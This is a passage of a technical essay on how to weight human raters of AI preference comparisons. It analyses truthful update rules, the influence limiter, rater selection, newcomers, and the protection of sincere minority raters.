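They also describe a rule, ELF-X, that is truthful however far ahead raters look. It holds a lottery for each comparison, in which a rater's chance of winning is

(1 − own loss + plain average loss) / N

Under ELF-X, a rater's share is the probability that they have won the most lotteries so far. With the five raters from the first section, the always-accurate rater A wins 27% of the lotteries and rater E, who has the highest loss, wins 14%. Honesty is best because the lotteries are independent, and an honest report maximizes the rater's own chance of winning while minimizing each rival's. In the football data, ELF-X had higher regret than the weighted-score update, particularly with many forecasters, and nobody has proved that its regret is sublinear. Freeman and colleagues expect the weighted-score update to be the better choice in practice, even for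 raters who look ahead, and four millionths of the total share does seem a small drawback.

### Raters who want to change the model

All these results assume that weight or share is the rater's goal. The introduction to Hao and Duan's 2024 paper gives a different motive, that raters want to pull the system "towards their own preferences". The paper's model has raters maximize their total weight, on the reasoning that they need weight to have influence. But a rater who wants weight only for influence will at some point give up weight to influence the system, and the truthfulness proof does not consider this.

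A rater who has built up weight loses little of it by misreporting. Even if the rater reverses every report in a round, the linear update removes at most a fraction α of the weight, or 5.3% in the 500-round example. Reversing one comparison in a batch of 1,000 removes at most 0.005%, and a rater who holds most of the total weight can decide that comparison's label without the other raters.

In the repeated example, rater A is always right, B always reports 0.5, and A has 99.9% of the share after 500 rounds. If A then starts to report the opposite of the truth on every comparison, its weight shrinks by about 5.3% a round and B's by 1.3%. Because B starts so far behind, A still has half of the share after about 160 rounds. The system's total loss over those rounds is about 147, compared with about 15 over the first 500.

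The system's regret at the end is nevertheless close to zero, because the best single rater's reports were also bad. A's reports have lost about 162 in total, B's about 165, and the system about 162. Measured against A's actual beliefs instead of A's reports, the regret is about 162. The theorem does not limit this second figure, because the truthfulness proof does not cover A.

A larger step size would not help. A gained 0.25 on B in each honest round and loses 0.75 to B in each dishonest one, so one dishonest round cancels the gain from three honest ones. Under the exponential update with η = 0.5, A would fall level with B after 167 rounds. Computing weights from only the latest 50 rounds would cut this to 13, and the linear update would remain truthful for raters who want weight. But learning would be slower. At α = 0.053, A's share could then never exceed the 43% that it reaches after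 50 rounds in the earlier table.

The developer would probably notice a total reversal long before round 160, but a rater who lies selectively is harder to deal with. Suppose that from the first round, A reverses every comparison on one subject, which makes up a fifth of each batch, and is exactly right on the rest. A's average loss is 0.2, still below B's 0.25, so A's share keeps growing and reaches 79% after 500 rounds. The combined preference on the reversed comparisons is then about 0.11, even though the first response is better, so the system trains in the wrong direction on the subject A cares about. Separate weights for each subject would expose A if the developer had chosen the right subjects in advance.

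*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that when raters have a stake in the result, any training algorithm under which they cannot gain by misreporting must, in the worst case, do k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of raters.

### The influence limiter

A developer can limit the harm that a dishonest rater does instead of trying to make every rater honest. Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami proposed a way to do this in 2007 for recommender systems, where sellers may create fake accounts to promote their products. A simplified version for preference labels gives each rater a reputation R, which starts close to zero, and handles each comparison as follows.

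1. The system starts with a neutral prediction of 0.5 and takes the raters in some order.
2. Each rater's influence β is equal to R, or to 1 if R is above 1.
3. After a report r, the system changes its prediction to (1 − β) × old prediction + β × r.
4. When p arrives, the system adds β × (loss of the old prediction − loss of r) to the rater's reputation.

Suppose a rater with R = 0.01 reports 1 when the prediction is 0.5. The prediction moves only to 0.505. If p turns out to be 1, the rater's reputation rises to 0.0125, and if p is 0, it falls to 0.0025. Reputation can never become negative, because the two losses differ by at most 1 and β is never larger than R. A rater who wants the highest expected reputation after the next outcome does best by reporting honestly, because the report enters the formula only through its squared loss.

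The limit on harm follows from the convexity of squared loss. Because the new prediction is an average of the old one and the report, the rater can raise the system's loss by no more than

β × (loss of r − loss of the old prediction)

Over any number of comparisons, the net harm a rater does to the predictions is at most the reputation they lose, which cannot be more than the reputation they started with. A rater who starts with a reputation of 0.01 can therefore do a net harm of at most 0.01 over the whole project. A hundred fake accounts, each starting at 0.01, could together do a harm of at most 1, which is the difference between one perfect prediction and one completely wrong one.

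Under the linear update, influence is relative, so if all five raters are careless, they still share 100% of it. The limiter would leave the prediction near 0.5 until a rater improved on it. It also gives no influence to raters who only repeat what others have said. In the earlier example, three raters always choose the longer response. The first would move the prediction, and the second and third would each add less than the one before.

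This protection slows the start for honest raters. A rater who always leans the right way and is off by 0.2 has a loss of 0.04, compared with 0.25 for a neutral prediction. Each comparison then multiplies the rater's reputation by 1.21, so going from 0.01 to full influence takes 25 comparisons. A starting reputation of 0.001 would cut the possible harm to a tenth and add only 12 comparisons. The start is slower if other raters have already made the prediction accurate, and a good rater who comes late in the order may gain very little reputation. If p arrives only in weekly batches, the system can keep the bound by using mean losses over each batch, but the rater then needs 25 weeks to reach full influence.

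The limiter bounds *net* harm, so a rater can still undo as much good as they have done. In the 500-round example, with one update a round and no other rater contributing, A would reach full influence after 21 rounds and then gain 0.25 a round, reaching a reputation of about 120. Each completely false report would then lower that reputation by 0.75, so A could again mislead the system for about 160 rounds. The system would do no worse overall than if it had always answered 0.5, but that may not help the people who use the model in those last 160 rounds.

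A developer could put a ceiling on reputation. With a ceiling of 5, a rater who turned dishonest could do harm of at most 5 from that point on, and six completely false rounds would halve their influence. But a ceiling also gives the most trusted raters a reason to withhold what they know, because a bad forecast can still lower their reputation while a good one can't raise it. If a rater at the ceiling believes the probability is 0.8 and the prediction so far is 0.5, the safest report is 0.5, because it leaves their reputation unchanged whatever happens.

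### What each guarantee covers

| Scheme | Honesty is best for a rater who wants | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Linear update | The highest expected weight, over all rounds | Raters who want share or dislike risk can gain slightly by misreporting |
| Exponential update | The highest expected logarithm of weight | Raters who want expected weight exaggerate, by very little in large batches |
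| Weighted-score update | The highest expected share in the next round | Raters who look further ahead can gain, by four millionths in the known example |
| ELF-X | The highest expected share in any later round | No proof of sublinear regret |
| Influence limiter | The highest expected reputation after the next outcome | Raters can spend the reputation they have earned |

In every row, honesty means an honest forecast of the reference signal, which on questions of taste may differ from the rater's own preference.

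Developers have some control over which row applies, because they decide how to pay raters. If they divide a fixed budget by share, raters will compete for share, and the weighted-score update fits best. If they pay each rater in proportion to weight, whatever the others earn, the linear update fits best. Payment has much less influence on a rater who cares about the model itself. None of the first four schemes covers such raters, and the limiter only ensures that they cannot do more harm than good. A developer who suspects there are such raters would do better to look for people who are accurate in general but poor on one subject than to choose between update rules whose best reports differ by a few thousandths.

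## Weighting raters who label little or join late

The update rules so far assume that every rater judges every comparison in every round, which few people do. When Freeman and colleagues limited their football data to people who had forecast every game, they kept 302 of 15,702, about 2%. A developer who can't discard that many raters has to weight people who label little, skip weeks, or join when others already have long records. Hao and Duan treat the extreme case in which only one rater reports per round, but they leave the case where raters see only some of the prompts to future work.

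### Asking one rater per round

The system draws one rater, with probability θ equal to that rater's share, and uses that rater's reports to label the whole batch. This saves money and time, but the round provides no evidence about the other raters. If the system always chose the rater with the highest weight, a good rater who started with one unlucky batch might never be chosen again. The system therefore has to choose low-weight raters sometimes and accept worse labels in those rounds.

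The usual correction for raters' unequal chances of being asked is *importance weighting*, which divides a rater's loss by that rater's chance. If a rater has a 2% chance and a loss of 0.25, the system records a loss of 12.5 when it asks and zero in the other 98% of rounds. The recorded loss averages 0.25, which matches the true loss, but the total grows in rare, large jumps.

EXP3, the standard algorithm for this problem, puts these corrected losses into the exponential update:

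new weight = old weight × exp(−η × loss / θ)

If raters are honest, its regret grows in proportion to √T. Hao and Duan use the same argument as for the exponential update to prove that it is not truthful. Dividing by θ raises the effective learning rate to η/θ, which gives some raters a much stronger incentive to exaggerate. With one comparison per round and η = 0.016, a typical value for five raters and 2,500 rounds, a rater who believes 0.8 does best to report 0.803 if they have a 50% chance of being asked, and 0.94 if they have a 1% chance. The raters with the lowest weights therefore have the most reason to exaggerate. As before, large batches reduce the effect. With 20 unrelated comparisons per round, the best report for the rater with a 1% chance is only 0.808.

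### The mixed selection rule

Hao and Duan replace the exponential with a linear rule. Each rater has an inner weight g, which starts at 1. After the system has asked a rater and learned p, it makes two changes for that rater and none for the others:

new g = old g × (1 − α × loss × (1 − α/θ) / θ)

new w = (1 − β) × new g + β

The recommended step sizes are α = √(ln N / (7NT)) and β = 2√(N ln N / (7T)). For N = 5 raters and T = 2,500 rounds, α is 0.0043 and β is 0.043. Because β sets a minimum for every weight, each rater's chance θ of being asked is always at least 0.86%. This is twice α, so the factor 1 − α/θ is never below one half. A rater's weight therefore always falls linearly as their loss rises, and a rater who wants the largest expected weight does best to report honestly. With 25 raters, however, the formula puts β above its permitted maximum of 1 in any project shorter than 46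 rounds.

Hao and Duan claim that regret grows in proportion to √T. Their argument works for a system that chooses raters in proportion to g, but the actual probabilities depend on w, which also includes β. Adding β is harmless only while the g values are much larger than β. Every g keeps shrinking unless its rater has no loss, and once they are all far below β, every weight is about β and the system again chooses raters nearly uniformly at random.

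Suppose the best of five raters has an average loss of 0.2 and the other four have 0.4. If we follow the average path of the weights over a project of 250,000 rounds, the chance of asking the best rater rises from 20% to 67% after about 33,000 rounds, then falls to 21% by round 93,000 and stays near 20%. Average regret is about 0.14 per round, compared with 0.13 in a project of 2,500 rounds. If regret grew like √T, the longer project's average regret would be a tenth of the shorter one's. This doesn't show up in the paper's simulations because their best rater is almost perfect, with an average loss of about 0.003, so that rater's g hardly shrinks. For that case, the same calculation gives a 79% chance of asking the best rater after 2,500 rounds, close to the paper's figure of nearly 80%.

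The problem can be fixed by setting a rater's chance of being asked to (1 − β) times the rater's share of the total g, plus β/N. The floor then shrinks along with the weights, and the √T argument holds. The resulting bound is about 4√(TN ln N), which for five raters guarantees an average regret of 0.05 after about 51,000 rounds. The linear update needs 2,900 rounds for the same guarantee when all five raters report every time.

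### When being asked is a cost

Under the mixed selection rule, a rater's weight can never rise, and it can fall only when the system asks that rater. Hao and Duan say this gives everyone a turn, since the weights of raters the system asks often drop below those of the others. But a rater who wants a high weight does better by not answering, because anyone who is less than certain expects to lose some weight by answering.

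The proof of truthfulness covers only the answers raters give, not whether they answer. Suppose one of the five raters in the example, with an average loss of 0.4, signs up and then ignores every request. If the system makes no update when it receives no report, that rater's weight stays at 1 while the others' weights fall. After 2,500 rounds, the system sends about three quarters of its requests to that rater.

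The developer can assign a loss of 0.25 to each unanswered comparison, which is the loss a rater would get by always reporting 0.5. An honest rater then never expects a larger loss from answering than from skipping. Paying raters for each answer would also help. Mortazavi and colleagues motivate the one-rater problem with an agency that pays the forecaster it selects a fixed sum, such as $1,000, and pays the others nothing. Forecasters then want the agency to choose them, and their chance of future work is their reputation.

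### Raters who want the system to ask them again

In 2020, Freeman and colleagues proposed WSU-UX, an algorithm for raters who want to be asked again. It applies the weighted-score update to importance-weighted losses, and it chooses raters mostly in proportion to their share of the total weight, with a small equal chance for everyone. Raters maximize their expected chance of being asked in the next round by answering honestly. The proof also shows that a rater's share never rises right after they answer. It stays the same if their loss is zero, and otherwise part of it passes to the other raters.

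The drawback is a regret bound proportional to T^(2/3). With five raters, it guarantees average regret of at most 0.05 per round only after about 8 million rounds. Mortazavi and colleagues showed that a better proof cannot improve this rate, even though WSU-UX did only slightly worse than EXP3 on the football data. For any values of the algorithm's two parameters, some sequence of losses makes regret grow at least in proportion to T^(2/3) once T is large enough. In the difficult cases they consider, the best rater's estimated loss is highly volatile for much of the project, but that rater still has the lowest total loss at the end.

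Volatility hurts because the linear update adds an extra penalty for uneven losses, as described earlier. With η = 0.005, a rater who has a 1% chance of being asked and a loss of 0.25 loses 12.5% of their share each time they answer, ignoring the other raters' losses. If the same expected loss were spread over 100 equal steps, their share would fall by 11.8%.

*Incentive-compatible Bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024) removes the handicap by multiplying the loss by 1 − η/θ before the update. In the example, this halves the penalty to about 6%, a larger correction than the imbalance requires. An exact correction would involve the square of the loss, which would make the update nonlinear, so raters could gain by misreporting. The overcorrection does not matter much, and the regret of WSU-UX drops to order √(TN ln N).

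Their other remedy, LB-Prod, does not divide by θ. Suppose five raters have equal shares, η is 0.05, and the rater who answers has a loss of 0.25. That rater's share falls from 20% to 19.8%, and each of the others rises to 20.05%. The amounts the others gain depend on the squares of the shares, which lets the algorithm work without importance weighting. A rater with a small share is asked rarely, so that share changes slowly but never jumps. A third algorithm in the paper also has worst-case regret of order √T, but its regret grows only with ln T if the raters' average losses are stable and one rater is clearly the best.

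| Scheme | Honesty is best for a rater who wants | Worst-case regret grows like | Rounds to guarantee 0.05 per round, five raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed selection | The highest expected total weight | √T as claimed, but T in the example above | About 51,000 with the repair |
| WSU-UX | The highest expected chance of being asked next | T^(2/3) | About 8 million |
| LB-Prod | The highest expected chance of being asked next | √(T ln T) | About 200,000 |

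The two 2024 results are compatible. The lower bound applies to the original WSU-UX. Mortazavi and colleagues left open whether another truthful algorithm could reach √T, and Zimmert and Marinov show that one can. The lower bound also does not rule out a √T result for the mixed selection rule, which contains the same correction with α in place of η. That rule assumes that raters care about their weight. It is not truthful for raters who care instead about their chance of being asked, because they would gain a little by understating their confidence. Zimmert and Marinov leave open what happens if raters look beyond the next round.

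All three schemes train on one person's reports at a time, so raters' errors can't cancel out. A developer who can afford two or three reports per comparison will usually get better results by collecting them.

### Raters who judge different comparisons

The linear update again rewards absence if it changes only the weights of those who reported, which is the obvious way to use it with a few raters per comparison. At α = 0.053, a rater with an average loss of 0.04 has a weight of 0.35 after labeling for 500 rounds. A rater who labels nothing for 500 rounds still has a weight of 1, and so has almost three times as much influence on returning.

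Unequal difficulty has an even larger effect. Suppose two raters always know the exact probability that p will be 1. One receives comparisons where that probability is 0.9 and has an average loss of 0.09. The other receives closer comparisons, where it is 0.6, and has an average loss of 0.24. After 500 rounds, the first rater's weight is 55 times the second's, even though both forecast perfectly.

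Scoring each rater relative to the others who judged the same comparison solves both problems. Before the update, the system subtracts the others' average loss from the rater's own loss. A rater can't affect the others' losses, so honesty still gives the highest expected weight in the next round. A rater as accurate as the others neither gains nor loses weight, whether the comparisons are hard or easy, so they gain nothing by staying away. This method needs at least two raters per comparison. The regret bounds from earlier sections also assume that everyone reports, so they do not automatically apply here.

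### Newcomers

Hao and Duan prove a bound on how long a more accurate newcomer needs to overtake an established rater under the linear update:

rounds needed ≤ ln(incumbent's weight / newcomer's weight) / (α × difference in average loss)

They conclude that the mechanism adapts quickly because the weight ratio enters only through its logarithm, but that logarithm is divided by α times the gap in average loss, which is small. If the newcomer has a tenth of the incumbent's weight and an average loss lower by 0.1, the bound at α = 0.053 is ln 10 / 0.0053, or about 430 rounds. That is over eight years of weekly updates. In the 500-round project for which this α is meant, a newcomer who arrives after round 70 would not catch up before the end. The bound is also nearly exact. With average losses of 0.04 and 0.14, the newcomer needs about 430 rounds, compared with 46 under the exponential update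 with η = 0.5.

The developer decides whether a newcomer starts with a tenth of the incumbent's weight. If newcomers start at 1, as all raters do at the beginning of the project, they have more weight than any incumbent who has made an error. A poor rater could then reset their weight to 1 by leaving and returning under a new name. A low starting weight prevents this, but good newcomers then need years to gain as much weight as incumbents.

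Testing newcomers on old comparisons avoids much of this trade-off. A newcomer judges, say, 200 past comparisons for which the system already knows p, and starts with the weight that someone with the same average loss would have today, which after t rounds is (1 − α × average loss)^t. This weight is no longer linear in the loss, so newcomers can gain by exaggerating slightly. At round 500, the best report for a belief of 0.8 is 0.813. Chance is a bigger problem, because the average loss over 200 comparisons has a standard error of up to 0.035, and an error of that size changes the starting weight by a factor of 2.5.

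### Short records

When chance has a large effect on a rater's record, the estimate should stay close to the average for all raters until there is enough evidence to move it. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. The Beta prior from Hao and Duan's analysis of EM does it for accuracies:

estimated accuracy = (a + number right) / (a + b + number of labels)

The developer can set a and b from the raters with long records. If their accuracies average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, then a is 14 and b is 6, so the prior counts as much as 20 labels. The table shows how this prior changes the log-odds weights from the discussion of Dawid–Skene.

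| Record | Raw accuracy | Vote weight | Shrunk accuracy | Vote weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 right of 5 | 1.00 | Infinite | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| 1 right of 5 | 0.20 | −1.39 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 50 right of 100 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 90 right of 100 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.87 | 1.87 |

Without shrinkage, a newcomer with five right answers would outvote everyone else combined, and one with four early mistakes would have their votes counted in reverse. Even with shrinkage, someone who has guessed through 100 labels would gain by starting again as a new rater, because a rater with no record has an estimate of 0.70. The developer can remove this incentive by verifying identities, or reduce it by basing the prior on the first labels of past newcomers, including those who later left.

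If there is no reference signal, the estimates depend on agreement, and the number of labels matters less than whose labels they overlap with. After m shared comparisons with a colleague of accuracy c, the standard error of a newcomer's estimated accuracy is at most

0.5 / (√m × (2c − 1))

With 150 shared comparisons, that is 0.05 if the colleague's accuracy is 0.9 and 0.20 if it is 0.6. A developer would need 16 times as many comparisons with the weaker colleague to get the same precision. Newcomers should therefore start with comparisons that the strongest raters have already judged. The formula assumes that the colleague's accuracy is known and that the two raters make independent errors, so using several colleagues is safer than using one.

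### Forgetting old rounds

Raters get tired or learn, and new models produce different kinds of responses, so an old record may not reflect a rater's current accuracy. The developer can gradually reduce the influence of old records by raising each weight to a power slightly below 1, such as 0.98, before each update. A loss from 50 rounds ago then has about 36% of its original effect.

In the newcomer example, forgetting reduces the time to overtake the incumbent from 430 rounds to about 110, because the incumbent's head start fades too. But like the 50-round window, it also limits how far apart the weights can get. If two raters' average losses differ by a steady 0.1, the linear update at α = 0.053 never gives the better rater more than 1.3 times the other's weight, while the exponential update at η = 0.5 allows a ratio of about 12. Forgetting is therefore useful only with a fairly large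 step size. It also slightly weakens the truthfulness of the linear update, since honesty still gives the highest expected weight in the next round but not in every later one.

The fading should depend on how many comparisons a rater has judged, not on how many rounds have passed. Otherwise a rater with a poor record could stay away for 50 rounds and return with almost two thirds of the penalty gone.

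## Protecting honest raters who disagree with the majority

Every update rule described so far lowers the weight of a rater whose reports are far from the reference signal, whatever the reason. The developer wants this on questions of fact, but on questions of taste it also lowers the weight of people who read both responses carefully and honestly preferred the less popular one.

### Preference and forecast

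"Which response is better?" can mean "which do you prefer?" or "which will most people prefer?" As the example of the poems showed, Hao and Duan use one number for both, and their proof covers only the forecast. If u is a rater's own preference and q the forecast, a rater who reports u has an expected squared loss of

(u − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is a rater's penalty for reporting their own taste, and it is small only if that taste is close to the users'. The second term applies to any forecaster with belief q.

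Suppose 80% of users prefer the first response and all the raters know this. If two equally honest and careful raters each report their own u, the one with u = 0.9 incurs a loss of 0.01 and the one with u = 0.1 incurs a loss of 0.49. The second rater can avoid this loss only by reporting 0.8, which contradicts their own preference.

Clear instructions help only if the scoring matches them. A developer who asks raters for their personal preferences but scores them against users' choices rewards them for ignoring the instructions.

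### How fast a minority loses its share

Suppose users split 80/20 on every comparison and 100 raters split the same way. Majority raters report 0.9 and minority raters 0.1. The reference signal is one random user's choice, α is 0.053, and each round has enough prompts that a rater's mean loss is close to its expected value.

A majority rater then loses 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17 on average, and a minority rater loses 0.65. Each round, majority raters keep 99.1% of their weight and minority raters keep 96.6%. After 100 rounds, the minority's share of the total weight has fallen from 20% to 1.8%. Under the exponential update with η = 0.5, the same drop takes about 10 rounds.

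The table adds some other kinds of rater for comparison.

| Rater | Average loss | Weight after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts users' choices and reports 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Majority rater reporting own preference | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Always reports 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Reports 0.1 or 0.9 at random | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Minority rater reporting own preference | 0.65 | 0.03 |

Someone who clicks at random ends up with nearly four times the weight of the sincere dissenter.

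The developer may not notice, because the system's expected loss hardly changes, going from 0.164 at the start to 0.167 after 100 rounds. But the combined preference rises from 0.74 to 0.89, and a reward model fitted to it would learn a score gap of 2.04 instead of 1.05.

The first response wins with either set of weights in these comparisons, but in others the minority's share of the weight decides the result. Suppose the majority raters slightly prefer the first response and report 0.55, while the minority raters strongly prefer the second and report 0.1. With equal weights, the combined preference is 0.46, so the second response wins. After 100 rounds of the updates above, it is 0.54, so the first response wins.

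Raters rarely disagree about everything. If the two groups split on only a fifth of the comparisons and all users and raters favor the same response on the rest, the minority's share is 13% after 100 rounds and 1.9% after 500. The share falls more slowly than it would if the groups disagreed on everything, but it falls for every comparison, including those where nobody disputes the minority raters' judgment.

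The artificial rater that reports the plain average, suggested earlier as a guard against drift, gives honest dissenters little protection. Its average loss is 0.164, barely below the majority raters' 0.17, so after 100 rounds it holds only about 1% of the weight.

### Whom quality filters remove

Few datasets can show whether this happens to real people, because a test needs answers from both genuine raters and known spammers, and researchers usually delete the spammers' answers. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) considered 22 datasets and found two usable. In one, 123 people judged 350 items for harmfulness, and the dataset's creators had identified 19 of the people as spammers. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers, answered 16 questions about their experience of crowdwork.

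They ranked the raters with three common methods and removed the lowest-ranked ones. MACE, a relative of Dawid–Skene, estimates how often each rater gives the true answer instead of following a personal habit. CrowdTruth scores raters on their agreement with others, adjusting for ambiguous items. The third method used each rater's average Cohen's kappa with the other raters.

In the survey of workers, no method at any setting classified raters more accurately than removing nobody. Removing a spammer adds one correct classification and removing a genuine rater subtracts one, so at least half of the people removed were genuine. On the harm ratings, MACE and kappa did better than removing nobody only when they removed less than 10% of raters, and they did best at 2% to 4%. At 4%, a filter removes about five people, so at least 14 of the 19 spammers would remain. Once the filters removed more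 than about 5%, the average labels moved away from the genuine raters' labels.

The filters fail partly because they target the wrong behavior. Most of the spammers gave answers that resembled everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. A rater who always gives the most common answer agrees with other people fairly often. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, gives this rater exactly zero, but it gives a negative score to a sincere dissenter who agrees with others less often than chance would predict. A filter based on kappa therefore removes the dissenter first.

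This evidence covers agreement-based filters on harm ratings and survey questions, not squared loss on comparisons of model responses. The datasets' creators may also have mislabeled some people as spammers or missed others. Still, a weighting scheme changes the influence of every rater, not only the lowest 4%, so it could distort the labels more than a cautious filter would.

### Does disagreement follow groups?

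For decades, researchers who combined raters' labels assumed a single correct answer and treated disagreement as error. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, traces the shift from that assumption to models of how raters differ. Disagreement that follows people's backgrounds or values should be predictable, unlike careless disagreement.

The evidence is mixed on how much raters' backgrounds explain their ratings. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues in which conservative raters were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. It also cites 2023 work by Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues in which demographics explained little of the variation.

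Ivey and colleagues found both patterns in their own experiment. They trained classifiers to predict each demographic group's ratings in POPQUORN, a dataset of politeness and offensiveness ratings, and tested them on raters left out of the training data. For politeness, the classifiers did better when the training labels could differ between groups than when all groups shared one label. For offensiveness, there was no significant difference. When they read the offensiveness examples, they found most of them highly subjective. For instance, some people might object to vulgar words in an encouraging message, while others might overlook an insult that they took as sarcasm. People can sincerely disagree in these ways without dividing along demographic lines.

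Ghafouri and colleagues asked whether personal traits also predict who is inconsistent. They fitted a statistical model to 97 raters of PluriHarms, a dataset of harmfulness ratings, with predictors that included race, gender, age, income, politics and psychological measures. These predictors explained almost none of the differences in consistency. A group's members may therefore lean in a particular direction without being less consistent than other people, so a developer can't use group membership to find careless raters.

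### Telling dissent from noise

Comparing a rater with an expert is a poor way to tell honest disagreement from carelessness. In the earlier example, based on the model of Liu and colleagues, a careful rater with the expert's taste matched the expert 68% of the time. A careful rater with the opposite taste would match only 32% of the time, and could raise that to 50% by guessing without reading. Liu and colleagues think a rater is unlikely to oppose the expert on most comparisons. But a perfectly careful rater who opposes the expert on only a fifth of comparisons matches 61% of the time, the same as a rater who shares the expert's taste but is careful on only 60% of comparisons and guesses on the rest.

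Repeating comparisons tests whether raters agree with themselves, so it doesn't penalize honest raters for disagreeing with the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They estimate that 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. With 20 repeats and a pass mark of 15 matches, someone who guesses every time passes only 2% of the time. But a rater who matches their own answers 80% of the time fails 20% of the time, so a developer should not remove people based on one such test.

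A second test checks whether a rater's judgments are consistent across related prompts. Someone who consistently prefers concise answers should do so for recipes as well as travel advice. A developer can also show raters two prompts with the same meaning in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues found one rater who gave a harm score of 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The average rater also scored the reworded version about 15 points lower. It did not contain the phrase "ignoring alarms", so some raters may have seen a real difference rather than scoring carelessly. Whoever writes the test has to decide which prompts are equivalent, and in this study one researcher made that decision.

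Ghafouri and colleagues also propose an *inconsistency ratio*, which needs no repeated items. They group the harm prompts by theme and compute

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

A ratio well below 1 shows that a rater's scores follow the theme, but the rater may or may not have considered views. Such a ratio has been interpreted as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones, but the ratio never compares two answers to the same question. Suppose one rater judges each prompt by its severity and gives scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 within every theme. The ratio is about 1, even if the rater would repeat every score exactly a month later. Another rater, who scores everything about child safety at 90 and everything about finance at 10 without reading past the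 topic, has a ratio of 0.

Filtering by the ratio makes the labels stricter, because the half of the raters with lower ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The ratio alone can't show whether their judgments are better or whether the filter has removed sincere people with milder views. The 18.6% of flipped prompts mentioned in the first section also seems to combine two counts. The appendix counts 17 flips when only the more consistent half of the raters vote and 11 when only the less consistent half do, and 17 flips are only 11% of the dataset's 150 prompts.

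Some raters are consistent and sincere but interpret the question differently from others. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Repeating items can't reveal this difference, so the developer has to interview raters about how they read the instructions, or analyze whether particular items work differently across groups. A clearer instruction may then remove the disagreement.

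Agreement between pairs of raters can also help distinguish honest dissenters from random clickers. Suppose each rater independently gives their own group's usual answer 90% of the time. On a comparison where the two groups' usual answers are opposite, a minority rater agrees with another minority rater 82% of the time and with a majority rater 18% of the time. A random clicker agrees with everyone half the time.

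To see whether dissenting raters agree with one another, the developer needs raters who have judged the same contested comparisons, ideally 20 or more. Raters in MultiPref typically shared far fewer, so a developer would have to plan the overlap in advance. Agreement alone also doesn't prove that raters are sincere. If the developer groups raters by who agrees with whom, three raters who always choose the longer response will look like a minority with a sincere, stable preference.

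No single test separates all these cases, but together they do fairly well.

| Test | Random clicker | Always picks the longer response | Sincere dissenter | Reads the question differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated comparisons | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Gold questions where the longer response is plainly worse | Fails about half | Fails | Passes | Usually passes |
| Agreement with the majority | Middling | Depends on how often the majority prefers length | Low on contested topics | Varies |
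| Agreement within own group | Middling | High with others who do the same | High | High with others who read it the same way |

Only sincere dissenters and raters who read the question differently pass the first two tests, and interviews can distinguish between these two groups. Fleisig and colleagues also suggest using information beyond the labels, such as the time raters spend on each item.

### Why equal weights are not the answer

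On factual questions, abandoning weighting to protect dissenters would harm the dissenters who are right. Rater A in the five-rater example was a minority of one, and gained most of the weight only because the linear update used a reference signal from outside the group. A specialist who contradicts a common misconception about a drug would gain weight in the same way, provided that the signal does not come from people who share the misconception.

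Careless labels also harm training. Liu and colleagues cite several studies that report error rates above 20% in preference datasets, and others showing that training is highly sensitive to such errors. Calling a label an error assumes that a correct preference exists, so these rates may include some sincere dissent, but carelessness probably accounts for part of them.

One careless rater can distort a small group's average more than a large group's. If five raters represent a group whose members report 0.1, and one of the five always reports 1, the group's average rises to 0.28. In a group of 20 raters who report 0.9, one person who always reports 0 lowers the average only to 0.855. In the politeness experiment of Ivey and colleagues, keeping every raw label preserved errors as well as dissent, and classifiers trained on those labels generally predicted people's ratings less well than classifiers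 trained on combined labels. Even combining the labels by majority vote helped.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends deciding how objective or subjective a task is before deciding how to handle disagreement. A weighting scheme would then use the ordinary update for questions with a correct answer and one of the following alternatives for the others. Many prompts raise both kinds of question. For medical advice, a developer might ask raters separately whether the answer is correct and whether its tone is reassuring, and apply accuracy weights only to the first question.

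### Remedies and their costs

The table shows the minority's share on the contested comparisons under the linear update. It uses the earlier example, in which raters and users split 80/20 on a fifth of the comparisons and agree on the rest.

| Scheme | After 100 rounds | After 500 rounds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight per rater | 13% | 2% | None beyond the basic scheme |
| One weight per rater and topic | 2% | Almost 0% | Shorter records, and a good list of topics |
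| Influence set half by weight, half equally | 17% | 11% | Careless raters also keep influence |
| Scoring against users from the rater's own group | 20% | 20% | Group data on raters and users |
| Weights based only on forecasts | 20% | 20% | A second question, and preferences that nobody scores |

Keeping separate weights for each topic helps raters who know some subjects better than others, but it leaves dissenters worse off on the topic in dispute. Minority raters keep their full 20% of the weight on topics where everyone agrees and lose nearly all of it where they disagree with the majority. A developer can avoid this by updating weights only on factual topics and leaving them equal on matters of taste.

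Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model offers some support for considering topic when judging a rater's reliability. Harm themes accounted for about half of the variation in the inconsistency ratio that the model's predictors left unexplained, while differences between raters accounted for only about a tenth. One reliability number per rater would miss most of that variation. However, some themes may contain a wider range of prompts, which would raise the ratio for everyone.

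The simplest protection is to divide half of the total influence among raters by weight and the other half equally. The equal half does not depend on anyone's reports, so the update rule's incentives stay the same. A hard minimum, such as never letting a rater's share drop below 0.5%, is riskier because raters who have reached it lose nothing by clicking at random. Both methods also protect raters who were careless from the start, so a developer should first remove those who repeatedly fail the repeat and gold-question tests.

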